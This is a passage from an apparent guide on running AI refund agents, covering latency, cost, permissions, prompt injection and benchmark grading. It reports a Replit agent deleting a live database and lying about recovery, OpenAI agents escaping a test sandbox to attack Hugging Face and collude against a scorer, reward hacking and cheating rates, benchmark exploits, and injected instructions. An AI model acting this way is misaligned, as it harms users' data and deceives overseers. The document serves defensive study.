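A retailer needn't expect such a collapse after every busy spell. A surge of 33% did no lasting harm in the same set-up, and the busiest ten minutes in two production records were only 16% to 49% above the hourly average. In simulations, however, surges of 25% to 50% caused a collapse when the server was already close to its limit. A separate team found the same kind of collapse, which *Inside the Trap* (2026) analyses. Lu and colleagues list retries among the known reasons such failures persist, so a client that retries aggressively could prolong one.

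The proposed remedy is a scheduler that gives each session a fixed priority, limits how many can start and turns away the excess when demand stays too high. On real processors, a partial version achieved 1.2 to 1.7 times the useful throughput of the best alternative tested. A retailer that uses a vendor's API can't change the vendor's scheduler, but it can limit how many of its own tasks run at once, queue the rest itself and stop runs for customers who have left the chat.

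### Fallback models, saved progress and caching

A fallback model takes over when the usual one fails. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which classifies 156 serious incidents, recommends automatic switching to speed up recovery. A fallback helps only if it doesn't depend on whatever has failed. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records 78 minutes in which Anthropic reported errors on Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other models at the same time. Switching from Opus to Haiku during that period would have helped little.

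A model from another vendor gives better protection, but it may respond differently to the same instructions and schemas, so the retailer should run its full set of tests on the fallback too. If the fallback does worse on refunds, the agent could use it only to answer questions, and employees could handle refunds until the main model is available again.

The harness stores the trajectory after every step, so a run that fails at the last of twelve calls can resume there. Without the stored trajectory, a twelve-call run that fails at a random point repeats five or six completed calls on average. The harness should look up the order again before resuming, because the parcel may have left the warehouse in the meantime.

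Vendors offer prompt caching, which reuses key-value caches to make repeated input cheaper and faster to process. It works only if the new input begins with the same tokens as the old one, so the retailer should put its standing instructions and tool schemas first and the case details after them. If the input begins with the current time, nothing after it can be reused. Vendors also discard cached input after a period of inactivity, so a customer who replies the next morning will probably wait a little longer.

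Attempts to save on cached input can go wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, which made Claude Code forgetful and repetitive. The changing input also caused more cache misses, which probably explains why users reached their usage limits sooner.

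### Different outputs from the same input

Server load can change what a model writes. Developers who want repeatable output set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token instead of choosing with some randomness. Even then, the same input often gives different outputs.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which the company sent a Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

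Because computers round numbers, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 again gives 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Processors keep more digits, but the order still matters slightly. The software chooses the order partly according to the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. When there are few requests, for example, it may split a long sum between several parts of the processor.

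These differences are tiny and only matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. For order 4817, one token might begin a call to search the rules and the other a call to cancel the order. A rounding difference could then change the first action, and the rest of the run would depend on that action.

Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition does not depend on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a small model, the change raised the time for 1,000 short replies from 26 seconds to 42. A company that hosts its own model can accept slower replies where it needs exact repeatability, but a customer of an ordinary API usually cannot choose to do so.

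Faults at the vendor can have much larger effects. In August and September 2025, three bugs reduced the quality of Claude's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another corrupted token generation, and the third, in a compiler, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

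Users also reported worse answers from Claude Code in spring 2026. The caching bug was one of three causes. Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning in March to shorten long waits, and in April it added an instruction to keep replies short. Anthropic's usual tests had found no problem with that instruction, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The API was unaffected, so a retailer calling it from its own harness would not have seen these problems, but an agent built with Anthropic's Agent SDK could have been affected.

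### An agent in a tourism company

VIVID, the system that Fang and colleagues timed, is unusual because its developers published both test results and figures from daily use. Staff at a city's state-owned tourism company use it to work with orders, revenue reports and other records through 73 tools. The company needed to run the model on its own machines, so the developers chose Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it on 1,601 examples.

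They tested it on 283 requests. The search for tools included the right one among its top five results 88.77% of the time. When it did, the model chose that tool 82.45% of the time, and when the choice was right, all the arguments matched the reference 80.69% of the time. The strict success rate is the product:

0.8877 × 0.8245 × 0.8069 ≈ 59.06%, or 167 of 283 requests.

The developers had removed ambiguous requests, and most of the remaining ones needed only one business tool, so longer or vaguer requests would probably fail more often. On the other hand, a small change in an argument counts as a failure even if the result would have been useful.

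The developers made the system faster in two ways. After each stage, they cleared the key-value cache of search results and old tool calls that the agent no longer needed. Over 20 requests, this reduced the average time from 5.8 seconds to 3.8 (34.4%) and the 95th percentile from 10.2 seconds to 7.5. They also improved the ordinary software behind the tools. The five slowest tools became 81.1% to 92.3% faster, and the slowest went from 3.7 seconds to 0.5. In a load test of the service that lists the tools, 2.6% of requests failed, which a better language model would not have fixed. The failures stopped when the developers raised a connection timeout from five seconds to fifteen.

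An earlier version of VIVID had already run for three months at the company, which has more than 1,500 operational staff. That version processed 2,375 orders, and fewer than 1% had an error at the end. The average time per order, including the time people spent on it, fell from ten minutes to less than two.

A success rate of 59% is compatible with a final error rate below 1%. The success rate is the share of test requests that the model got entirely right in one attempt without help. The error rate is the share of real orders that were still wrong after employees had been able to change the tool, correct the arguments, ask for another answer or stop the run. The orders may also have been easier than the test requests. If the model had failed on 41% of orders, employees would have had to correct more than 97% of its failures to get the error rate below 1%. Fang and colleagues do not say how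 often employees intervened, so it is unknown how much of the low error rate was due to the model and how much to the employees.

The order team shrank from between 15 and 20 people to three, but the reduction can't be attributed to faster order processing alone. The team handled 2,375 orders in three months, or about 26 a day. At ten minutes each, those would take a little over four hours, less than one person's working day. The team must have had other duties, or the ten minutes left out much of the work.

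### Cost per completed task

Vendors charge by the token, but a retailer pays to get refunds done. The useful figure is

cost per completed task = (model + tools + human work + cost of mistakes) ÷ tasks completed correctly.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) notes that reasoning models can cost less per token but more overall, because they generate more tokens. For example, a model that generates 50,000 tokens at $2 per million costs 10 cents, while one that generates 10,000 tokens at $5 per million costs 5 cents.

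Failures usually matter more. Suppose failures are easy to spot, and an employee finishes each task the agent gets wrong at a cost of $5.

| | Cheaper agent | More expensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost per attempt | $0.10 | $0.25 |
| Task success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Average cost of employees' work per task | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Cost per completed task | $2.10 | $0.75 |

The agent that costs two and a half times as much to run is therefore much cheaper overall. If employees must check every task to find the failures, both totals go up. At $30 an hour, two minutes of checking costs $1, more than the model cost of either agent.

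Model prices have fallen quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, used six benchmarks to measure how fast the price of a given level of performance fell over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all levels of performance, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI is less sure that they will continue. *The Price of Progress* gives generally lower estimates, partly because it accounts for the extra tokens that recent models use.

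These estimates are for a fixed level of performance, so a company that always moves to the newest model may see its bill stay the same or rise. They also leave out employees' wages. If the model cost of the more expensive agent in the table fell 40-fold, from 25 cents to less than 1 cent, the cost per completed task would fall only from 75 cents to 51. Raising the agent's success rate from 90% to 95% at today's price would save slightly more.

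## Limiting what an agent is allowed to do

An agent that gets 95% of refunds right still makes errors, and their cost depends on what the software lets it do. A retailer can write "never refund more than $200 without approval" in the agent's instructions. This makes the model less likely to call for a $500 refund, but if it does so anyway, the software that executes its calls will issue the refund. If the retailer puts the $200 limit in the refund function instead, a $500 call returns an error.

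The difference matters more at high volume. If an instruction fails once in 1,000 runs, a shop with 500 refunds a day will see a violation about every two days. Instructions are still useful for judgments that are hard to put into code, such as when to make an exception for a loyal customer.

### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-English requests. After about nine days, the agent deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

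Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and, by SaaStr's count, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only a written instruction. Lemkin had not realised that the agent's development sessions used the same database as the live app, and nothing prevented the agent from deleting the data.

The agent then wrote that recovery was impossible, but the rollback worked, as Lemkin posted on 19 July (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A model generated that explanation just as it generated the false statement about recovery, so it is poor evidence of why the deletion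 happened. There is better evidence that a permission check was missing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and wrote that this should never be possible.

Masad announced separate databases for development and production within days. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot modify the database itself. This is a much stronger protection than another warning to the agent. It is incomplete because publishing an app also applies the agent's structural changes, such as deleting a column, to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the owner's approval, but a careless owner could still approve a harmful one.

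### The limits on one refund

The retailer should start by giving the agent its own login instead of an employee's. The payment system can then distinguish the agent's refunds from everyone else's, and the retailer can shut the agent out by disabling one account. The harness should keep passwords and other secrets out of the model's input. A login that expires after fifteen minutes does less harm if somebody steals it, but a run that waits overnight for a customer's reply will need a new one.

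The next decision is whether the agent acts with its own rights or the customer's. Suppose the customer types 4871 instead of 4817. With its own rights, which cover every order in the shop, the agent could cancel a stranger's order. With only the customer's rights, it could not pay a refund at all, because customers can't issue refunds to themselves. The refund function should therefore require both:

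permit refund = (the customer owns the order) and (the agent's role includes refunds).

The first condition should be checked against the customer's sign-in, not the model's inference about who is writing, just as document search should check the user's identity. Limits like this inconvenience customers with unusual cases. For example, someone who received the coffee machine as a gift doesn't own the order, so an employee has to handle the return.

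Order lookup and rule search don't need to change any data, so the retailer can give them read-only access. If they read from a copy of the database, as Replit's agent does, the copy may lag slightly and order 4817 may appear unshipped when the parcel has just left, so the cancellation tool should check the live record. Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, since an agent that can read a customer's address can put it in an email to someone else.

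A spending cap limits the total damage. The harness already rejects any refund larger than the customer's payment, but a faulty update could still make the agent refund every order it looks up. With a cap of $5,000 a day, the shop would lose at most that much daily. The payment system has to track the total, because each run has a record of only its own refunds. The cap allows 56 refunds of $89 each, so on a busy day the 57th customer has to wait for an employee, even if the claim is valid.

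Before issuing a refund, the refund tool can show a preview of the order, the amount and the card. It should take these details from the shop's records, because a summary by the model could repeat the model's mistake. If the model changes the amount afterwards, the tool should require a new preview. The preview adds a few seconds to each refund.

Some actions also need a person's approval, especially those the retailer can't undo. A customer can place a cancelled order again, but the retailer may struggle to recover a refund and can't unsend an email. If an employee had to approve every refund, a customer who wrote at 11 p.m. would probably wait until morning, and employees with hundreds of requests a day might stop reading them. The retailer could require approval only for refunds above $200. A later section covers how to choose which actions need approval.

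An approved call goes to whichever payment system the harness is connected to. During development, this should be a test copy with invented customers and no real money. The retailer has to maintain the copy, and an agent that works there may still fail on the live system if the two behave differently. The copy must also be isolated from real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. A refund agent is unlikely to do anything so elaborate, but it could send real money by mistake if its test copy contains a live payment password.

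If a wrong action gets through, the retailer needs a way to reverse it. Replit can restore a production database to an earlier point in time, but doing this to undo a single wrong refund would erase every order placed since that point and would not bring back the money. The retailer could instead hold each refund for 30 minutes before sending it to the payment provider, so that an employee can stop it. Customers would hardly notice, since card refunds often take days. The retailer still needs backups for larger accidents, and the agent's login should not be able to delete them.

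Finally, the harness should write an audit log that the agent cannot edit. For each action, it should record the login, the customer, the arguments, the company rule the agent relied on, any approval and the payment system's response. An employee can then find out what happened without relying on the agent's own account, which may be wrong, as it was at SaaStr. Keeping the log takes little time, but somebody has to read it, and the retailer must protect the personal data it contains.

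Some evidence suggests that logs would reveal most misconduct. By June 2026, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from METR, which evaluates AI models, included 25 incidents that combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. However, the list would probably not include an incident in which the agent had erased the evidence.

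### Instructions hidden in emails and documents

These limits matter even more when someone is trying to misuse the agent. A model receives its standing instructions, the customer's email and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Vendors train models to give priority to the developer's instructions, but this only makes it less likely that the model will follow a sentence in an email as if the retailer had written it. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) uses the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that place instructions in content the agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page. An attacker might use hidden text to request a refund that the retailer's rules forbid, or another customer's address.

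A filter that scans incoming text can stop some of these attacks, but attackers can reword their text until it gets through. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the security company Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that a plain command to ignore earlier instructions used to be enough. Attackers now write long passages that gradually come to look like ordinary context. A very strict filter would also block emails from real customers, because an honest email about order 4817 is itself a request for action.

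Whatever the email contains, the refund function's permissions let it pay only the card used for that customer's order, and never more than the price. The retailer could also require an employee to approve every action after the agent reads text from outside the company. That would suit an agent that occasionally opens a supplier's document, but the refund agent reads a customer's message in every run, so an employee would have to approve everything it does. Even with the limits on the refund function, an injected instruction can obtain a refund that is within those limits but against the rules.

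Testers need to measure an agent's usefulness as well as its resistance to attacks, because an agent that ignored all its email would resist every attack sent by email but would also fail to process any refunds requested that way. They can run the same tasks with and without injected instructions, then count how many tasks the agent completes in each condition and how many attacks succeed.

Suppose a filter reduces successful attacks from 3 in 100 to 1 in 100, but also reduces the share of honest refund requests that the agent completes from 92 in 100 to 80 in 100. If one email in 1,000 is an attack, then among 100,000 emails the filter prevents two successful attacks and leaves almost 12,000 more honest customers waiting for an employee. For refunds of $89, the filter isn't worth having. It might be worth having if one attack could expose the whole customer list, although removing the agent's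 access to that list would be better.

The most recent comparison of leading models comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026. One of its tests estimates the chance that at least one of 15 injection attacks succeeds. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a translation of TechCrunch's report, gives 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with the Claude models close behind. Open models did much worse, at 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company that hosts an open model should therefore test it against injection attacks before giving it any tools that move money.

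These figures are success rates across multiple attacks, not for single attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attack and 2.3% to about 0.16%. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one attack will probably resist similar ones, but a model with a low score is still vulnerable.

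Gray Swan's public contests, which cover requests for harmful help as well as injected instructions, support the same conclusion. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so even the most resistant model sometimes failed. In a contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts succeeded. The two contests used different models and targets, so their similar success rates don't show that defences have stopped improving.

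### Cheating without an attacker

An agent can also misuse its permissions when nobody is attacking it. Reward hacking can distort a model's training, and it also happens once the model is in use. For example, if the retailer judges its agent by the number of complaints it closes, the agent might mark a complaint as resolved without paying the refund.

Gray Swan's tracker reports how often agents built on 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. An agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that undermined it, or crossed a boundary. In one scenario, the task was to free up space in a shared store of software files. An agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

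| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom results is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The results for Google and Anthropic show that a model's version can matter as much as its maker. Models that resist injected instructions may still cheat. Google's Gemini 4 models were among the most resistant, yet they cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

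A retailer can't read these rates as the share of its refunds that will involve cheating. An average over 25 scenarios can hide a problem concentrated in one of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, but it would be unsuitable for a business whose work resembled that scenario. Cheating also requires an opportunity. If every scenario offers a shortcut but only one refund in 200 does, a model that takes 4.1% of its opportunities would cheat about once in 4,900 refunds, and a model that takes 62.8% would cheat about once in 320. The retailer would have to estimate from its own cases how often refunds offer a shortcut.

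Other tests give different rates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1% of the same number, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Those models are older than the leaders in Gray Swan's ranking and the tasks were different, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is real.

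User reports are closer to ordinary work. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. About 43% involved overeagerness, 17% destructive actions and 6% reward hacking. Nobody verified the complaints, and the number of uneventful runs is unknown, so the complaints can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They suggest that a business should worry at least as much about an agent that does more than it was asked as about one that games a score.

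An agent's setting can greatly change its behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. If the retailer's agents can read notes on earlier cases, the retailer should remove improper refunds from those notes, including those an employee caught.

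## How agent tasks are tested and graded

Limits on the refund function reduce the cost of a mistake, but the retailer still has to find out how often its agent makes one. Testers run the agent on invented cases in a copy of the shop's systems and compare each result with an answer that experts agreed on beforehand. This comparison is difficult because the agent can issue the right refund and still break a rule along the way.

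### A test for order 4817

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) defines a test task as a description of the user's situation, the expected behaviour and the initial state of the database. The company rules and tools usually stay the same across a set of tasks. A task for order 4817 could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting database | Order 4817: one coffee machine, $89, paid by card, not shipped. Order 4790: a grinder for the same customer, already shipped. Order 4871: another customer's kettle |
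| Company rules | Customers may cancel any order before it ships and get the full price back on the same card |
| Simulated customer | Wants to cancel the coffee machine and get the money back, gives the order number only when asked, and leaves once the agent confirms the refund |
| Permitted tools | Order lookup, rule search, cancellation, refund |
| Required end state | Order 4817 cancelled, one refund of $89 to the original card, no other record changed |
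| Forbidden actions | Paying before the cancellation succeeds, changing another order, revealing another customer's details |

The grinder and the kettle are in the database to test whether the agent cancels the wrong order. If the database contained only order 4817, the agent could not make that mistake.

A language model plays the customer, because scripted replies stop making sense when the agent asks something unexpected. Microsoft's *Taming Complexity* (2025) includes instructions for such a model to behave like a non-technical user, stick to its task and never point out the assistant's mistakes. The last instruction makes the test stricter than real life, since a customer who saw a refund of 89 cents would object and give the agent a chance to correct it. Testers can also vary the customer's manner. One of Microsoft's simulated users types short commands and picks options by number.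 The retailer could add a customer who types 4871 by mistake.

### Three verdicts on the same run

Suppose the agent cancels order 4817 and refunds $89 without searching the company rules, then tells the customer that the money will arrive today. A check of the database passes this run, because the records match the required end state. A check of the trajectory fails it, because the agent never looked up the rules. An LLM judge that scores the conversation on four questions might give it three points out of four, because no document supports the promise that the money will arrive today.

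Other runs produce other combinations.

| What the agent does | Database check | Trajectory check | LLM judge that sees only the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the rule search, cancels, refunds, promises the money today | Pass | Fail | 3 of 4 |
| Cancels but never refunds, and says the refund is on its way | Fail | Fail | 4 of 4 |
| Makes one extra, harmless lookup and does everything else right | Pass | Fail, if the calls must match a list exactly | 4 of 4 |

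The database check is the most reliable of the three for tasks that involve money. Software can run it as a short query, for example to confirm that order 4817 has exactly one refund, for 8,900 cents. The check has to ignore values that change in every run, such as confirmation numbers. It also has to cover the whole database, or it will pass an agent that refunds the right order but also refunds another item by mistake. It can't detect anything that leaves no record in the database, such as a false promise or a leaked address.

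Testers can check a trajectory by comparing the agent's tool calls with a list of expected ones, using two measures:

recall = expected calls that the agent made ÷ all expected calls

precision = expected calls that the agent made ÷ all calls that the agent made.

Microsoft computes precision and recall for both function names and arguments, but its main "reliability" score averages only the two recall figures. An agent that pays the correct refund and then also refunds somebody else's order could therefore score 100%. In Microsoft's own sample output, reliability is 1.0 although argument precision is 0.88. A retailer that copies this method should give precision at least as much weight as recall, because unrequested actions are among the most expensive errors.

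A test that requires an exact list of calls fails agents that reach the right result by another reasonable route. It is usually better to set a few conditions that every acceptable run must meet, such as making no refund call before a successful cancellation. A run then counts as solved only if it meets these conditions and passes the checks on the database and the final message, much as CRMAgentBench requires.

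### How far to trust an LLM judge

Software cannot easily check whether a message to a customer is accurate and clear, and people take a long time to do it. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that an experienced annotator needed about 20 minutes to review the flagged errors in one customer-service run. At that speed, 200 runs would take about 67 hours, so businesses use LLM judges.

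Pisupati and colleagues tested how good these judges are. Two open models attempted retail tasks from τ-bench, and one of them also wrote code for data analysis. Open models then judged every step, seeing only what had happened up to that point, and explained any error they flagged. Three data scientists, each with over ten years of experience, labelled every flag as "spot on", right about where the error was but poorly reasoned, or unjustified.

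To find out whether the experts agreed with one another, the researchers had all three label the same 15 trajectories and calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The experts reached 0.78, which is good but shows that people also sometimes disagree about what counts as an error.

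The strongest judge agreed with the experts on the location of an error about 88% of the time and on the reasoning about 65% of the time. Roughly one flag in eight was therefore a false alarm, and a developer who used the judge's explanations to repair the agent would be misled about a third of the time. Agreement improved with more capable judges and with more reasoning, so the best closed models of late 2026 may well do better.

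These figures measure precision only. The experts reviewed trajectories in which a judge had flagged something and did not search for errors the judges missed. If 100 steps contain errors and a judge flags 50 steps, 44 of them correctly, its precision is 88%, but it has missed 56 of the 100 steps with errors. For a retailer deciding whether to release an agent, missed errors are more dangerous than those the judge catches.

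The retailer should therefore use ordinary software to check everything that can be verified from the records, and give the judge narrow questions about the rest, such as whether the message promises a date. Before trusting the judge's answers, employees should grade a sample of runs, including some that the judge passed. The sample should also include failed attempts to manipulate the judge, since the judge's input includes the agent's output, which can contain text that sways the grade.

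### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench in 2024, and many later tests of customer-service agents copy its design. A language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop. The agent must resolve the customer's request through conversation and tool calls while following the company's rules. At the end, software compares the database with the correct final state and checks whether the agent gave the customer any required information, such as a price. The test has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks.

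τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools. Someone whose phone has no connection may have to change a setting on it, and the agent can't do this for them. It has to explain the step, wait, and work out from the customer's report what to try next. A shop has the same problem when a coffee machine leaks and only the customer can look underneath it.

Yano, Hirako and colleagues (*J-tau*, 2026) translated the three sets of tasks into Japanese, replaced American names, addresses and prices with Japanese ones, and found errors in the original in the process. They also ran the English version with its original scoring and with a correction. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs of each task, with the original score first and the corrected score second.

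| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 / 87.3 | 84.5 / 81.3 | 82.7 / 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 / 87.3 | 84.2 / 80.7 | 98.8 / 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 / 86.7 | 88.3 / 88.9 | 99.7 / 98.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7 / 80.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 | 91.2 / 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.3 / 74.0 | 86.7 / 72.2 | 96.5 / 80.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3 / 28.7 | 85.3 / 50.9 | 98.7 / 52.0 |

Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score of the closed models on the Japanese version, with 90.7% on airline tasks, 84.5% on retail and 99.4% on telecom. Newer models have come out since, but their improvement can hardly show in the telecom scores, because several models already solve almost all of those tasks.

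### Faulty scoring, faulty tasks and faulty customers

The last row of the table shows how bad scoring can distort a ranking. The original software treats an empty reply or a malformed tool call as an infrastructure fault, retries up to three times and, if the fault persists, leaves the run out of the average. However, the model itself often causes these faults. Qwen3.5-4B, which has only 4 billion weights, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with an empty reply. It still had the highest airline score of the 11 models that Yano and colleagues compared in this way, but the lowest after the correction.

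Suppose a retailer's agent receives 100 refund requests. It completes 45, makes a mistake in 10 and sends nothing in the other 45. If the runs where it sent nothing don't count, its success rate is 45 ÷ 55, or 82%, even though it completed only 45% of customers' requests.

For the three strongest models in the table, the two methods differ by less than four points, so their published scores are still usable. Some corrected scores are higher than the originals, probably because of chance differences between runs. The flaw matters most to a business that hopes to save money by using a small model.

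Yano and colleagues also found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid, even though other researchers had already revised τ-bench. In some of these tasks, the customer has several payment cards and the instructions do not specify which one to use, so the agent has to choose and passes only if its choice happens to match the reference solution.

A few such tasks can account for most of a strong model's failures. Going by the published percentages, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19 of 150 English airline runs under the corrected scoring, and 13 of those failures came from six invalid tasks. On the 41 airline tasks that the researchers left unchanged, it succeeded 95% of the time. A buyer who saw only the overall success rate of 87% would conclude that the model fails one airline case in eight, when faults in the test caused many of those failures.

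The simulated customer can also cause a run to fail. In the Japanese retail tasks, GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol attributed 36 of these failures to the simulated customer, 23 to the agent and four to the test software, though the exact split is uncertain because an LLM judged the causes. Yano and colleagues suspect that the model playing the customer followed its instructions less faithfully in Japanese than in English. A retailer should therefore read a sample of its own failed runs before blaming the agent.

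Even valid tasks may leave most of the company's rules untested. Koren and colleagues count a rule as covered if several tasks (three in their main experiments) contain a request that would break it. On the airline tasks of τ³-bench, the latest version, they estimated coverage at 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 46% with GPT-5.4. These estimates are rough, because the method showed only moderate to strong agreement with one person's ratings of 50 tasks, but both are below half. An agent could therefore score well while ignoring a rule that matters a great deal to the company.

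Test answers sometimes leak into an agent's instructions. *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard run at Princeton University, included an agent whose instructions contained worked examples, some of them taken from the test itself. The organisers withdrew the agent's results on 8 December 2025. A developer can make the same error without meaning to, by pasting last month's difficult cases into the agent's instructions and then testing the agent on last month's cases.

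The other results on that leaderboard also show that a ranking can mean little. The top eight entries range from 56% to 48%, a difference of four tasks out of 50, and each agent had only one run. A score of 56% cost $11 in model fees with o4-mini and $42 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### High scores without doing the task

A test can have valid tasks and still let an agent score without solving them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an automated auditor the team built to look for such weaknesses. BenchJack audited ten popular tests of agents in programming, web browsing, desktop computing and similar work, and on nine of them it found ways to get a near-perfect score without solving a single task. In April, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported an earlier announcement by the Berkeley team, which covered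 eight tests and included scores of 100% on six.

The auditor found 219 flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes. The most damaging were basic design faults. In some tests, the agent worked in the same environment as the grading software and could interfere with it. In others, the agent could access the reference answers or alter a report that the grader relied on. These faults usually affected every task at once.

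Wang and colleagues set out to break the tests, and an agent given an ordinary task may never try, so their results do not mean that the published scores of leading models are fake. But the paper also cites a coding model that got roughly a quarter of its correct answers on a well-known programming test by copying the known fixes from the project's history, and METR's finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Gray Swan's figures for newer models suggest that this tendency now varies widely between models.

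Repairs worked only on tests whose original design kept the agent well separated from the grader. One round of fixes stopped the old exploits almost everywhere, but the auditor found new ones when it tried again, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four tests. Further rounds brought that share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them.

τ-bench was not among the ten, but the lesson carries over to refunds. The required end state should sit on a machine that the agent cannot reach, and the grader should read the database directly instead of accepting the agent's report. Wang and colleagues also publish a checklist of 30 questions for test designers, which ends with trial attacks before release. The simplest trial is to run an agent that does nothing. If 30 of the retailer's 100 cases are requests that the agent should refuse, an idle agent passes the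 database check on all 30. The retailer should know that figure before it celebrates a score of 40%.

### Wider tests of business work

Customer service is a small part of what businesses ask of agents. EnterpriseOps-Gym, which Malay, Nayak and colleagues published in 2026, tests planning and tool use in business software whose records change as the agent works. *StarHarness* (2026) uses 103 of its IT-service workflows, in which agents handle incidents, system changes, help articles and user accounts. Database queries check the resulting state of the ServiceNow platform. τ-bench also checks the resulting state, but its procedures are shorter and involve fewer kinds of record.

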